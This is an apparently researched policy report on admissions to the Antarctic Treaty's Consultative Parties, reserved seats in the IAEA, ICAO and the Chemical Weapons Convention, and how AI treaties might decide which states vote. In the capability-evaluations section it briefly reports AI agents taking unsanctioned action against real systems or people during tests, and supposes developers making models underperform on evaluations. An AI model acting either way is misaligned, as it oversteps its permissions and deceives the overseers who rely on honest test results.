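Shibata calls this reasoning "extremely tenuous". The second step is weak because Article X concerns what people do in Antarctica. He also fears that if helping to break the Charter disqualifies an applicant, a member could object to a future applicant over its human-rights record. The argument is also unfair to applicants because it doesn't affect states that already have a vote, such as Russia, which launched the invasion and has kept its veto.

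He sees a narrower justification in the law of state responsibility. A state that suffers a wrongful act may suspend some of its obligations towards the state responsible as a countermeasure. On this argument, Ukraine could withhold its agreement from Belarus without claiming that a war in Europe endangers Antarctica. The other members could not use this argument in the same way, although the law requires them to cooperate by lawful means to end a serious breach.

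The scientific objections to Belarus may have had some merit, though Diplomatic Courier treats them as little more than excuses. Belarus has a station and expeditions, which would probably have been enough in the 1980s, but it reported only "dozens" of articles in 2023, and the members seem to expect more now. Either way, better science could not have won Belarus a vote while Ukraine objected to its part in the war.

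### Canada

Canada applied in 2021 with almost the opposite record. The table compares what the two applicants told the 2023 meeting.

| | Belarus | Canada |
|---|---|---|
| Station in Antarctica | One, in East Antarctica | None |
| Fieldwork | 15 seasonal expeditions | Places on other countries' expeditions |
| Publications | Several books and dozens of articles | About 1,500 journal articles |
| Joined COMNAP, the council of national programmes | 2015 | 2022 |

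In 2022, Russia and China questioned whether Canada's research was substantial. At the 2023 meeting in Helsinki, Canada said it understood that positions had not changed and asked the members to postpone its application until 2024. In Kochi, some parties acknowledged Canada's commitment to science but said it had reported few scientific and operational activities of its own through the treaty's online information exchange. The Italian foreign ministry's *Host Country Communique* (2025) reports that the 2025 meeting in Milan did not reach consensus on either applicant. Ferrada writes that Russia again questioned Canada's record at Hiroshima, given its lack of dedicated infrastructure and a fully developed national programme.

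Russia's objection has some basis in the treaty. Article IX(2) requires substantial research "there", in Antarctica, and many of Canada's 1,500 research papers could have come from work done elsewhere. Canada stressed how useful its Arctic facilities were for joint polar research. A government that reads the provision strictly could refuse Canada without an ulterior motive.

The members accepted the Netherlands in 1990 without requiring a station or a national expedition. Canada, which has no vote, publishes more Antarctic research than many states that do.

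The identity of the objectors also suggests that Canada's science was not the real problem. If it were, some objections would probably have come from governments friendly to Canada, but Ferrada and Daily Maverick name only Russia and China as objectors.

The scientific arguments can't establish governments' motives, because Belarus and Canada did well on different measures. A government that counts stations and expeditions can consistently support Belarus and refuse Canada, and one that counts papers can do the reverse. Each measure favours the applicant that the government using it would probably have preferred anyway. Canada could test Russia's sincerity by building a station or running regular expeditions of its own, but that would be expensive. Science may have played some part, but governments more likely raised the scientific objection for political reasons.

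### How the applications became linked

Ferrada describes a "linkage problem", in which opposition to one applicant made opposition to another more likely, although nothing in the treaty connects their applications. Objections from Ukraine and its supporters kept Russia's main ally from getting a vote, while objections from Russia and China kept out Canada, which many of Ukraine's supporters wanted to admit.

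The consensus rule lets a government block an application without giving anything up. The applicant usually tries again the next year, so the government can keep using its objection as leverage. According to Diplomatic Courier, Canada was reluctant to press its case in 2023 because it knew Russia had an effective veto.

Linking applications can also help applicants, because members can admit two at once. They accepted Italy and East Germany on the same day in 1987, during the Cold War, though this may not have been a bargain. Admitting Canada and Belarus together would need Ukraine's agreement, which Canada's other supporters cannot give on its behalf. Ukraine supports Canada, but it would have to accept a vote for Belarus, which helped Russia invade it.

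The evidence that the Canadian and Belarusian bids are linked is circumstantial, since Russia's stated objections to Canada are scientific. China's motives are harder to explain because Belarus is not its main concern. Ferrada's account of the Hiroshima discussion also names only Russia as questioning Canada's record.

As host of the 2026 meeting in Hiroshima, Japan encouraged the members to judge each application on its merits and not treat them as a package. The discussion was mostly about science, according to Ferrada. Members doubted whether other scientists could easily find and use Belarus's results, and thought its research covered too small an area and relied too heavily on cooperation with Russia. The Ukrainian delegation supported Canada's and Türkiye's applications but asked the meeting to postpone Belarus's, according to The Odessa Journal.

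The war came up elsewhere on the agenda. According to The Strategist's *Amid discord and disagreement, the Antarctic Treaty System is failing* (2026), Ukraine demanded the release of one of its scientists, whom it said Russia was holding on false charges. Russia rejected the accusation. The meeting ended without consensus on any applicant, and Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs reported that the members had encouraged all three to keep trying.

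### Türkiye and Colombia

Türkiye had not been part of the dispute between Canada's supporters and Russia. It is active in Antarctic science, and in 2022 SCAR elected a Turkish professor, Burcu Özsoy, as a vice president. Ferrada says Türkiye's application had strong support in Hiroshima but did not reach consensus. He does not name an objector or give a reason.

Türkiye may have failed because some members doubted its science. The deadlock may also have spread, so that a government with its own candidate waiting does not want to let another state go first. Ferrada warns that linkage may affect other applications in this way. The 2027 meeting should provide better evidence, because doubts about Türkiye's science will be a less convincing explanation if its scientific record grows and it is turned down again.

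Because of the problem with the Hiroshima agenda, the members have not yet discussed Colombia's request or commented on its research. If they take up the request in 2027 as planned, they will have four applications to consider, more than at any recent meeting.

### Does consensus get harder with numbers?

Suppose that each member has a 2% chance of objecting to an application and decides independently of the others. The application passes only if nobody objects, so with *n* members its chance is 0.98 multiplied by itself *n* times:

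| Members | Chance that nobody objects |
|---|---|
| 12 (Poland, 1977) | 78% |
| 24 (Ecuador and the Netherlands, 1990) | 62% |
| 29 (today) | 56% |

No government becomes stricter in this example. The chance falls only because there are more of them.

The number of governments that must agree doesn't explain the deadlock by itself, though. The Czech Republic needed the agreement of 28, only one fewer than an applicant needs now. And if Canada had had an independent 56% chance of approval at each meeting, the chance of it failing in all of 2022, 2024, 2025 and 2026 would have been about 4%.

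The assumption of independence is unrealistic because a government that objected last year will probably object again. Objections are also concentrated. If one member always objects to a particular applicant and the other 28 never do, the average rate of objection is only 3.4%. If all 29 members objected independently at that rate, the application would pass 36% of the time, whereas one constant opponent blocks it every time.

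Alliances can raise the chance that an application passes. If the 29 members belonged to ten blocs, each of which always acted together, there would be only ten separate decisions and the chance would rise to 82%. Negotiation can also remove an objection, as seems to have happened in 1990 with Ecuador's new station. Linkage lowers the chance, because an objection to one applicant leads to an objection to another.

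A larger membership also contains more pairs of governments that might quarrel. Twelve members form 66 pairs, and 29 form 406. But a quarrel between two members need not block an applicant. Argentina and Britain fought a war in 1982, and the next year both agreed to admit Brazil and India. Neither Brazil nor India had helped one member attack another, as Belarus has.

### Ideas for reform

Any formal change to the admission procedure needs unanimity, so the governments that benefit from a veto would have to agree to give it up. Under a two-thirds rule, an applicant would need 20 of the 29 votes. Belarus would have failed in 2024, since 18 members reportedly opposed it. Canada would probably have passed if Russia and China were its only firm opponents. Russia therefore has a reason to reject such a rule, and the claimant states have resisted majority voting since 1948.

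Shibata's proposals would leave the procedure alone and limit what the 2024 refusal can justify. He would have the members:

- use Article X only to urge applicants to approve existing measures, as they have done since 1977;
- read the preamble's reference to the UN Charter as a commitment to peace in Antarctica, and not as a test of conduct elsewhere;
- confine "current political circumstances" to an applicant that is actively helping one Consultative Party to attack another.

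These limits would let the members refuse Belarus without giving them a political ground for refusing Canada, Türkiye or Colombia. A government could still present a political objection as a scientific one.

In *Soft Consensus, Hard Stalemates* (2025), Nong Hong, who directs a US institute that studies relations with China, suggests more general remedies for vetoes in Antarctic bodies. Hong recommends giving scientific advice more authority, making negotiations more transparent and trying hybrid procedures that leave less room for repeated vetoes. Scientific advice on admissions would be hard to arrange because SCAR has refused to judge applicants. SCAR's assessment of the emperor penguin also did not persuade China.

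Transparency looks more achievable. The final reports usually refer to objectors as "some parties". If they named each objector and gave its reasons, outsiders could check whether a government had applied the same standard to Belarus as to Canada. Governments could still veto applications, but doing so inconsistently would be more embarrassing. South Korea, which supported the recent push for openness, will host the next meeting in Incheon from 17 to 27 May 2027.

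## Which other treaties and AI proposals give more say to the most capable states?

Several international bodies give extra weight to states that are strong in the field they govern. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which promotes civilian nuclear energy and inspects nuclear sites, reserves seats on its Board of Governors for the members most advanced in nuclear technology. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency that sets standards for air travel, does something similar for the main aviation countries, as does the Chemical Weapons Convention for countries with large chemical industries. In all three, other states hold the remaining seats. The Antarctic rule is stricter, because a state that doesn't qualify has no part in any decision.

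The most detailed draft treaty on frontier AI would leave all decisions to the United States and China, at least at first. It has no capability test for states that come after them, and no published proposal seems to have copied the Antarctic Treaty's test.

### Reserved seats

The rules for each council are in Article VI of the IAEA's statute, ICAO's election rules and Article VIII of the Chemical Weapons Convention. The ICAO figures in the table are for the council that took office in 2025 and come from ICAO's *Council States 2025-2028*.

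| Body | Seats tied to capability | What earns one | Who judges | Term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IAEA Board of Governors | 13 of 35 | Being one of the ten members "most advanced" in atomic technology, or the most advanced in a region that has none of the ten | The outgoing Board | One year |
| ICAO Council | 22 of 36 | "Chief importance in air transport" (10 seats) or the largest contribution to air navigation facilities (12 seats) | All member states, by secret ballot | Three years |
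| Chemical Weapons Convention's Executive Council | 16 of 41 | Having one of the most significant chemical industries in the region | The states of the region, before a vote of all parties | Two years |
| Antarctic Consultative Meeting | 29 of 29 | Signing in 1959, or substantial research in Antarctica | The existing Consultative Parties, by consensus | No limit |

The three councils rank states, whereas the Antarctic activity test sets a threshold that any number of states can pass. The Antarctic group could therefore grow from 12 to 29 without a treaty amendment. A top-ten ranking has a fixed number of places, so a rising nuclear power must either displace another state or be given a new seat.

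China needed an extra seat on the Board when it joined the IAEA in 1984. According to *A Long and Tiresome Journey* (Mayhew, 2026), a history of the Board drawn from the agency's archives, the Board recommended the seat unanimously and without discussion. China took its place that year, although the amendment did not enter into force until 1990. By then the members had argued for seven years over a few more elected seats for Africa, the Middle East and South Asia without agreeing on any. They were much quicker to make room for a state too powerful to leave out than for weaker ones.

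### Measuring "most advanced"

Only the Chemical Weapons Convention names the evidence for its test of capability. Each region identifies its industrial members from "internationally reported and published data", which outsiders can check. But the text applies the test only "as a rule", and the regional group must also take other regional factors into account. Countries are compared only within their region, so one with a large chemical industry by world standards could miss out on an industrial seat because its neighbours have larger ones. Western Europe and its associated states get five of these seats, and Eastern Europe gets one.

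ICAO's member states in effect decide by vote which states are of "chief importance" in air transport. Qatar and the United Arab Emirates are each home to a major long-haul airline, but they sit on the current council among the 14 states chosen to represent their regions, not among the ten of chief importance.

The IAEA's members have repeatedly tried to define "most advanced". When governments were drafting the statute in 1956, Egypt argued that countries claiming superiority in atomic energy should have to prove it. Burma feared that producers of nuclear material would gain a monopoly, and India warned that domination of the Board by a few industrial countries would create a colonial situation in the atomic age. Belgium, then a main uranium producer, thought producers should have seats by right because there could be no agency without them.

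The final statute counted the production of raw nuclear material as part of being "advanced", but gave no rule for weighing it against other factors, which left room for dispute. In 1977 the United States argued that technology and money should count alongside geography. Niger replied that it would be absurd for the regions with the main uranium producers to go unheard. Bangladesh remarked that the Americans had found a new definition of fair geographical distribution, based on technical knowledge.

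In 1982 Spain proposed giving the designated seats on the IAEA Board, which are reserved for advanced states, to the countries with the most nuclear generating capacity. The ranking would have used figures verified by the agency, and the number of seats would have increased automatically as the agency's membership grew. Spain projected that 20 states would qualify in 1983 and 23 by 1987. Generating capacity is easy to count, but using it would have changed the balance between regions. Chile objected that Latin America's share of the Board would shrink, and the Soviet Union saw no justification for so radical a change.

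A working group tried again in 1988. It compared six ways of dividing the Board's seats among the regions:

- the number of member states;
- population;
- the development of nuclear power;
- nuclear research capability;
- production of nuclear raw material;
- financial contributions.

Its report concluded that no single factor could settle the matter. In 1995 the Board set up a group of experts to work out indicators for the designated seats. By 1997 the experts had "a fair measure of support" for a list, but could not agree on how much each indicator should count. The Board's chair suggested adopting the list as non-binding guidance, in a package with other reforms, but the package failed. Mayhew finds that nobody has tried anything comparable since.

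As with the Antarctic members' 2017 guidelines, governments could agree on which factors were relevant but were unwilling to adopt a formula that would make the decision for them.

The IAEA has managed without a measure of which states are most advanced because the outgoing Board picks the next year's designated members, and it mostly picks the same states. An American delegate remarked in 1969 that the Board already had 11 "de facto permanent members". Iran has complained since 2015 of a "self-perpetuating, quasi-permanent membership". Iran's description is fair, since the states that hold designated seats help decide which states are advanced enough to have one. Antarctica's Consultative Parties judge newcomers in much the same way, but they never have to review their own status.

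### Losing a seat

On each of the three councils, a state can lose its place, at least on paper, because every seat has a fixed term. The IAEA's designated seat for Latin America went to Brazil in 1957, Argentina in 1963 and Brazil again in 1973. In each of those years, the other country held an elected seat on the Board. The two were probably taking turns, since it is unlikely that they traded the lead in nuclear technology twice in 16 years and that an elected seat happened to be free each time.

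In 2022 eleven states stood for the ICAO council seats reserved for states of chief importance, and only Russia failed. It received 80 votes and needed 86, while every successful candidate got at least 147, according to FlightGlobal, which said the war in Ukraine was almost certainly the reason. Russia tried to return to the council in 2025 but received 87 votes and needed 93, according to Gulf Daily News' *Moscow fails to win back UN aviation council seat in rebuke*. The assembly did not accept the Russian representative's request for another round of voting.

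Russia lost its seat because too few governments voted for it. They did not have to show that Russia had become unimportant in air transport, and no single ally could save its seat. At the Antarctic meetings, many of the same governments could act only against Belarus, which was applying for consultative status, and not against Russia.

An elected seat gives other states some leverage over a powerful one, which the Antarctic rule does not, but the seat no longer tracks capability very closely. ICAO's council now makes decisions about world aviation without a country that had been on its list of the most important states.

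The Chemical Weapons Convention has a milder arrangement. A state whose chemical industry had declined could lose its industrial seat at the next two-yearly selection, based on published figures and without any accusation of wrongdoing. It would still have the right to serve in one of the other seats when its turn came.

### What everyone else gets

Most IAEA members are not on the Board at any given time. Egypt complained in 1983 that the Board's share of the membership was falling, from 23 of 60 members in 1957 to 34 of 103 in 1973. The Board now has 35 of about 180 members, or about a fifth. Half of the Antarctic Treaty's 58 parties are Consultative Parties, so by a simple count the Antarctic system is more inclusive.

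Less capable states have more say in the IAEA and under the Chemical Weapons Convention than under the Antarctic Treaty. Each IAEA member has one vote in the General Conference, which elects 22 of the Board's 35 members and must approve the budget, new members and changes to the statute. The Chemical Weapons Convention gives every party a vote in its organisation's principal body, the conference. The conference seeks consensus first, but if there is still none after a 24-hour pause, it decides by a two-thirds majority. Every party also has a right to serve on the Executive Council by rotation, and 25 of the 41 seats do not depend on industry. Non-Consultative Parties to the Antarctic Treaty have no elected seats to stand for and no larger assembly to appeal to.

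The strong states on these councils usually cannot act alone either. If all 35 IAEA governors vote, an ordinary decision needs 18 votes and the budget needs 24. The 13 designated members could pass neither alone, though together they could block a budget. Belgium told the IAEA Board in 1985 that no reform would succeed unless it preserved such a "blocking third", however regrettable that might seem. The Chemical Weapons Convention's council needs 28 of 41 votes for a decision of substance, so its 16 industrial members could block one if at least 14 of them acted together, whereas under the Antarctic Treaty a single consultative party can block a decision.

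Majority voting also let the IAEA enlarge its Board despite opposition. In 1970 the Soviet Union and its allies fought a plan to expand the Board to 34 seats, partly because it gave Western Europe more designated seats. The General Conference adopted the plan by 54 votes to 9, with 13 abstentions, whereas under the Antarctic procedure any one of the nine opponents could have blocked it.

The IAEA's system is not easy to reform, however. In 1999 the members adopted an amendment that would enlarge the Board to 43 seats, 18 of them designated. Two-thirds of the membership must accept it before it takes effect, and by 2025 only 68 of the required 120 states had done so. The requirement was 96 in 2007 and has risen as new states joined. Since then, fewer than two states a year have accepted the amendment. At that pace, reaching 120 would take more than 25 more years, even if no other states joined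 the agency.

Elected seats can also shut states out. To stand for one, a country must belong to one of the IAEA's eight regional groups, and no group has to admit a country that applies. Kazakhstan spent more than three decades trying to join one. In 2025 it announced it would run against the Philippines for the Far East's seat, and it joined the Far East group after hurried negotiations on the floor of the General Conference. Twelve members still belong to no group. The consent of existing members matters here too, but only for a place on the Board, since all twelve can vote in the General Conference.

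The IAEA once tried something close to the Antarctic arrangement. African candidates kept losing elections to its Board in the early years, so in 1962 the Board invited Ghana and Tunisia to take part in its work with every right except the vote. Some governors objected to this as "second-class membership". The IAEA replaced this approach by amending its statute to guarantee Africa and the Middle East three seats on the Board, and the amendment entered into force in 1963. In the Antarctic system, the Consultative Parties offered the other parties a similar role without a vote in 1983, and those parties' status has hardly changed since.

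### An AI treaty run by two states

In November 2025, researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a US non-profit that expects superhuman AI built with present methods to end in catastrophe, published a draft AI treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). The treaty would halt work worldwide that could lead to AI substantially better than people at all cognitive tasks. The researchers want as many countries as possible to join. The United States and China would be the first two members of its governing Executive Council.

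The Council would decide by consensus. It would set policy and the budget, approve short-notice inspections and appoint the head of a technical body that runs the monitoring. Either of the Council's two members could veto the technical body's decisions, and the two would fund the regular budget.

Suppose that Brazil joined and one of its laboratories wanted to train a model with 5 × 10²² floating-point operations (FLOP), the arithmetic steps that engineers use to count compute. Below 10²² FLOP the draft requires no permission. Above 10²⁴ it prohibits training, with room for a few exceptions such as medical technology. (DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from 2025, took about four times that much.) The Brazilian run falls between the two limits, so this would happen:

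1. Brazil reports the run to the technical body before it starts, with the training code, the data and an estimate of the FLOP.
2. An American and a Chinese inspector go to the facility and check that the code uses only approved techniques.
3. Both inspectors approve the run in writing. Either can refuse or ask for changes.
4. The technical body monitors the training and can pause it if the model shows worrying abilities or behaviour.

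Brazil would have no matching power over a Chinese or American run. The Council could invite it to join a discussion and show it sensitive information, but Brazil would have no vote. Its position would resemble that of a Non-Consultative Party to the Antarctic Treaty, except that a Non-Consultative Party doesn't need any Consultative Party's approval for its expeditions.

The draft lets the Council grow, and Scher and colleagues expect it to take in other states "with significant power or specific leverage over AI development". They give no measure of power or leverage and deliberately avoid naming candidates. Membership would depend on what each state could bargain for when it joined. They do give a reason for keeping the group small: the agreement can adapt faster when fewer governments have to approve a change. MIRI's *Summary*, a shorter account written later, describes the Council as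 "initially and perhaps ultimately" the United States and China.

MIRI's researchers have in effect drawn up a list of essential signatories, as the State Department did for Antarctica in 1959, but theirs has only two states. Their draft has no equivalent of the activity test, so a third state that built up a large AI industry would have no claim to a seat, though it would be in a stronger position to ask for one.

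An activity test based on building frontier models would also make little sense in this agreement, because the agreement forbids building them. That may be one reason the draft refers to power and leverage. Leverage could include control over part of the chip supply, which a state can have without training large models.

Scher and colleagues say their Council is modelled on the Board of Governors of the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, but that Board belongs to the IAEA. The Council and the Board hold similar places in their organisations but otherwise have little in common. The IAEA Board has 35 members, most of them elected, and normally decides by simple majority. MIRI's Council would have two members with a veto each, and there would be no general conference to elect anyone. In these respects it is closer to the Antarctic system than to the IAEA.

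The draft has a way around a veto that neither the IAEA's statute nor the Antarctic Treaty offers. If delay would be a security risk, the head of the technical body can immediately change the compute limits or the boundaries of banned research. The change lapses after 30 days unless the Council approves it. If two governments disagreed, the old limits could still return after a month, but neither government could block the initial change. In Antarctica, by contrast, scientists' advice on the emperor penguin did not change the rules while China objected.

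### Auditors, inspectors and an open forum

Other recent proposals focus on checking what developers do. In *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)*, law professors Martin and Kelly (2026) argue that mutual restraint on frontier AI is the rational choice for both the United States and China. In *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* (2026), they argue that governments can constrain the development and release of frontier models in ways that others can verify and independently audit.

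If their argument about the United States and China is right, an agreement between the two would not need an elaborate voting rule, since each would gain from keeping it and nothing could happen without both. The difficult question is what to offer other states, which their argument does not address.

*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviews earlier proposals and puts forward its own treaty. Under it, developers training models above a compute threshold would face audits of their models, information security and management. An international network of AI safety institutes, the bodies that test advanced models, would have authority to pause development if it judged the risks unacceptable.

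Technical bodies rather than diplomats would then have the power to stop a project. That could work better than having governments vote on each case. It might also indirectly tie influence to capability, because a country without a competent institute would have little to contribute to the network's judgements. But an institute's order to pause a project would be a political act, whatever the evidence behind it. SCAR would not even rate Antarctic applicants' research, because that too would be political.

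Belfield (2025), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes an International AI Agency to harmonise and monitor countries' domestic rules, backed by a non-proliferation agreement for advanced chips. Governments that modelled the agency on the IAEA would have to decide who sits on its board, which the nuclear agency's members have argued about since 1956. The Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises as nuclear-weapon states only those that had exploded a device before 1 January 1967, so a country cannot join that group by exploding one later. Pakistan suggested in 1969 that only those states should have permanent seats on the IAEA Board, but found little support.

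The idea of limiting compute predates all of these texts. Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil proposed a treaty with a global cap on compute in 2023, and later drafts have added much more on inspection and on who would be in charge.

In August 2025, by contrast, the United Nations General Assembly created an annual Global Dialogue on AI Governance that is open to all member states, whatever their AI capability. It scheduled the first two meetings for Geneva in 2026 and New York in 2027. It also created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, whose 40 experts serve in a personal capacity for three years. No more than two of them may share a nationality or an employer, so the United States and China, which have most of the world's leading AI developers, face the same limit as every other country.

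Neither the dialogue nor the panel can bind a government. The dialogue is for discussion, and the panel summarises evidence without prescribing policy. AI now has the kind of universal forum that Malaysia wanted for Antarctica in the 1980s, but it cannot permit or prohibit anything, so it would not give a country a say over what American or Chinese companies build. The panel may still be useful to an AI treaty, as SCAR has been to the Antarctic Treaty, by giving the states that make the decisions an assessment that none of them wrote alone.

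### The missing Antarctic rule

None of these proposals uses Article IX(2) of the Antarctic Treaty. MIRI's incomplete list of precedents for its draft includes the IAEA's statute, the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the American–Soviet missile treaties and the Washington naval treaty of 1922, but not the Antarctic Treaty. An AI treaty in which states earn votes by demonstrating capability is therefore a thought experiment. Someone may have suggested it in a less prominent place, but it has not become part of the debate.

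The MIRI draft is the nearest thing to it, and the table shows how close it comes.

| | Antarctic Treaty | MIRI draft |
|---|---|---|
| Who may join | Any UN member | As many countries as possible |
| Who decides at the start | The twelve states that negotiated the treaty | The United States and China |
| How a later state gains a vote | It conducts substantial research and every Consultative Party agrees | It negotiates a place on the Council |
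| How decisions pass | Consensus | Consensus |
| Special powers of the deciding states | They may inspect any station | They may inspect, and the United States and China must approve larger training runs |

The two designs differ in principle only in the third row. Article IX(2) gives a newcomer a standard to meet and an argument to use if the members refuse it. Canada can point to 1,500 papers and ask which part of the treaty it has failed to satisfy. A state turned away by the MIRI Council could not make that complaint, because the draft would not have promised it anything.

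To work like the Antarctic Treaty, the MIRI draft would need a sentence entitling any party to a seat for as long as it does a substantial amount of a specified activity. The obvious activity is building frontier models, but AI safety research would be closer to what the Antarctic negotiators had in mind, and a treaty that halts frontier development could still allow it.

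## What could an AI treaty measure to decide who votes?

A clause like Article IX(2) in an AI treaty would need a measurable activity. Four candidates are compute that a state hosts or controls, a model trained above a FLOP threshold, scores on independent capability evaluations, and contributions to safety research or verification. The choice largely determines who votes. Of the United States, China, the United Kingdom, France and the United Arab Emirates, only the United States passes all four tests at every pass mark tried below.

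### Compute

Analysts measure compute in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would do the same work. Many of the public estimates come from Epoch AI, a research organisation that uses customs records to work out where AI chips go. This is possible because factories in Taiwan package nearly all advanced AI chips (何, 2026, *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距*). According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, 72% of AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including chips made there.

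If a vote required 5% of the world's compute, the United States and China would qualify. MUFG's *Relative AI Computational Power* (2026), a bank's summary of Epoch's estimates, puts the whole European Union below 5%, so France would not qualify. All countries outside the EU, the United States and China together hold about 5%, so Britain and the UAE would almost certainly not qualify either.

A country's share also depends on the unit. China has about 18% of the world's AI chips but only 10% of the compute, because many of its chips are less powerful.

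*The World's Top AI Superpowers in 2025*, a ranking by the data-centre company TRG Datacenters, gives a very different list. It credits the UAE with 23.1 million H100-equivalents, France with 2.4 million, China with 400,000 and Britain with 120,000. If a vote required one million, France and the UAE would qualify and China would not. TRG's figures can't all be for working chips. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* puts Google's 5 million H100-equivalents at about a quarter of the world total. That implies roughly 20 million worldwide, fewer than TRG credits to the UAE alone. TRG probably counted planned data centres, and a government that wanted a vote could do the same.

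Smuggling makes the real figures hard to check. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports, according to Juniewicz's *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*. In *No Red Flags*, Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026) estimate that Nvidia chips together drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts have reached China despite American restrictions. The Federal Reserve (2026) treats its own figures for China as lower bounds.

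An official count would need the methods Scher and colleagues propose for MIRI's draft treaty, including supply-chain tracking, mandatory reporting, monitoring of power consumption and surprise inspections. Much of the supply-chain evidence would have to come from Taiwan, which is not a UN member and which China claims as its territory.

A threshold set as a fixed amount of compute also goes out of date quickly. The world's capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, according to Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*. One million H100-equivalents was about 5% of the world total at the end of 2025. If the trend held, it would be 1.5% a year later and less than 0.5% a year after that. A threshold set as a share of the world total avoids this problem, but a state could then double its compute in a year and still lose its vote.

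### Training runs

A state would pass a FLOP test if a developer there had trained a model with more than a given number of floating-point operations. California's Senate Bill 53, a 2025 law on frontier AI, sets its threshold at 10²⁶ FLOP. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) uses the same threshold to decide which countries host a frontier developer.

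There are two common ways to estimate a training run:

- **From the chips.** An H100 can do about 10¹⁵ operations a second at the precision often used for training, and perhaps 40% of that in practice. At that rate, 30,000 of them would take a little over three months to reach 10²⁶ FLOP.
- **From the model.** Multiply the number of parameters (the model's adjustable values) by the number of tokens (pieces of text) in its training, then by six. Falcon 180B, which an Abu Dhabi institute released in 2023, had 180 billion parameters and trained on 3.5 trillion tokens, which gives about 3.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

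Schwab and colleagues treat the United States and China as the homes of frontier development. They class France and Canada as boundary cases because the leading developers there, Mistral and Cohere, were still below 10²⁶ on published estimates at the end of July 2026. A test at 10²⁶ would therefore give votes only to the United States and China. At 10²⁴, the upper limit in MIRI's draft, the UAE would also qualify with Falcon, and France almost certainly would with Mistral's larger models.

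Britain's result depends on how the measure treats Google DeepMind, which is based in London but has an American owner. Poleg, who charts training compute by country, splits credit for a model equally among the countries associated with it. That method could give Britain half the credit for a model that DeepMind built with Google's American teams. A rule based only on ownership would give Britain none.

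Outsiders can rarely check these estimates because developers seldom publish what they used. Inspectors could compare a developer's training records with the records of its chips, but the developer would have to give them access.

A government could also pass the test by spending enough money. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP takes about 70 million chip-hours on the assumptions above. At $2 an hour, a government could rent the chips for $140 million, train a mediocre model and claim a vote. A more skilful developer could build a better model with less compute and fail the test, for instance by training it on the outputs of a stronger model.

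A fixed compute threshold would become outdated even if nobody gamed it. Scher and colleagues point out that better algorithms and data let developers train more capable models each year with the same amount of compute. A threshold that marked the frontier when governments signed the treaty would later admit developers far behind the leaders.

### Capability evaluations

Independent evaluations come closest to measuring capability. An evaluator would give each state's best model the same unseen tasks, and every state whose model scored within a set margin of the top score would qualify for a vote.

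The best Chinese models trail American ones by several months or more on tests of mathematics, reasoning, coding and long tasks, according to Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*. In 2025 Scher and colleagues guessed that if American companies stopped AI development, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months, and that if both countries stopped, the next closest developer would probably need a couple of years. If a treaty gave votes only to countries whose models were within three months of the best, the United States would be the only voter. If the limit were a year, China would probably also vote, but Britain, France and the UAE would not.

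Britain's AI Security Institute has the experience to do this work, but China might not accept a British examiner. Evaluators would also need a right of access. Among the twenty jurisdictions that Schwab and colleagues mapped, only the EU legally requires model developers to carry out evaluations. Almost none of the evaluation bodies in the sample can act on what they find.

Testing has its own risks. In July 2026 the British institute reported nineteen events, across ten evaluation runs, in which AI agents took unsanctioned action against real systems or people. An evaluator that tested every applicant's best model would need very secure facilities.

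A state could cheat by training a model on questions like those in the evaluation, or by submitting a model that somebody else built. Many developers publish their models' weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves, and anyone can download these, adjust them and rename the result. To catch this, the evaluator would have to examine how each model was made, which means collecting the same private training records that the FLOP test requires. If the treaty also limited the most capable models, some developers would have a reason to make theirs do badly on the evaluation.

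Test scores go out of date faster than the other measures. A single new model can change the ranking, and a test stops being useful once every leading model can answer nearly all of its questions.

### Safety research and verification

Governments could instead base votes on work that makes AI safer or the treaty easier to enforce. They might count safety researchers, published studies, funding, completed model evaluations or inspectors lent to the treaty's technical body. A country without a frontier AI company could still help solve engineering problems in verification, such as building tamper-resistant mechanisms that show whether a chip is training a new model or running an existing one.

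A crude version of the test would use membership of the international network of government AI safety institutes. When the network launched in November 2024, its members included the United States, Britain and France, but not China or the UAE. Compared with a test based on compute, this one would give Britain a vote and take China's away. China's absence probably reflects diplomacy more than the state of its safety research, so a test based on the research itself might give it a vote.

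Other institutes could review the safety work, but they would have to decide how much is "substantial", which the Antarctic members never managed to define. Companies could also relabel ordinary product development as safety work, because many methods that make a model more reliable also make it more useful. Paper counts would have the same faults for AI as they do in Antarctica.

This measure would probably last longest, because a country with experienced inspectors in 2026 is likely to still have them in 2028, although they will need new tools.

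### The five states compared

The pass marks in this table are illustrative, and the results for late 2026 come from the estimates above.

| Test and pass mark | United States | China | United Kingdom | France | UAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% of the world's compute, by location | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |
| One million H100-equivalents, on TRG's figures | Yes | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| A training run above 10²⁶ FLOP | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |
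| A training run above 10²⁴ FLOP | Yes | Yes | Only if DeepMind counts | Yes | Yes |
| Best model within three months of the leader | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| Best model within a year of the leader | Yes | Probably | No | No | No |
| Member of the safety institutes' network at its launch | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | No |

Changing the threshold can alter the list of voting states as much as changing the measure. Lowering the FLOP threshold from 10²⁶ to 10²⁴ adds France and the UAE, and possibly Britain.

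Negotiators could draw up a table like this before they met, and each government would know which test to support. Britain would have good reason to prefer a test based on safety work. The UAE might prefer one based on spending, since it and Japan account for nearly two-thirds of disclosed investment in government-backed AI, according to CNAS's *The Rise of Sovereign AI*.

### Companies, rented chips and copied models

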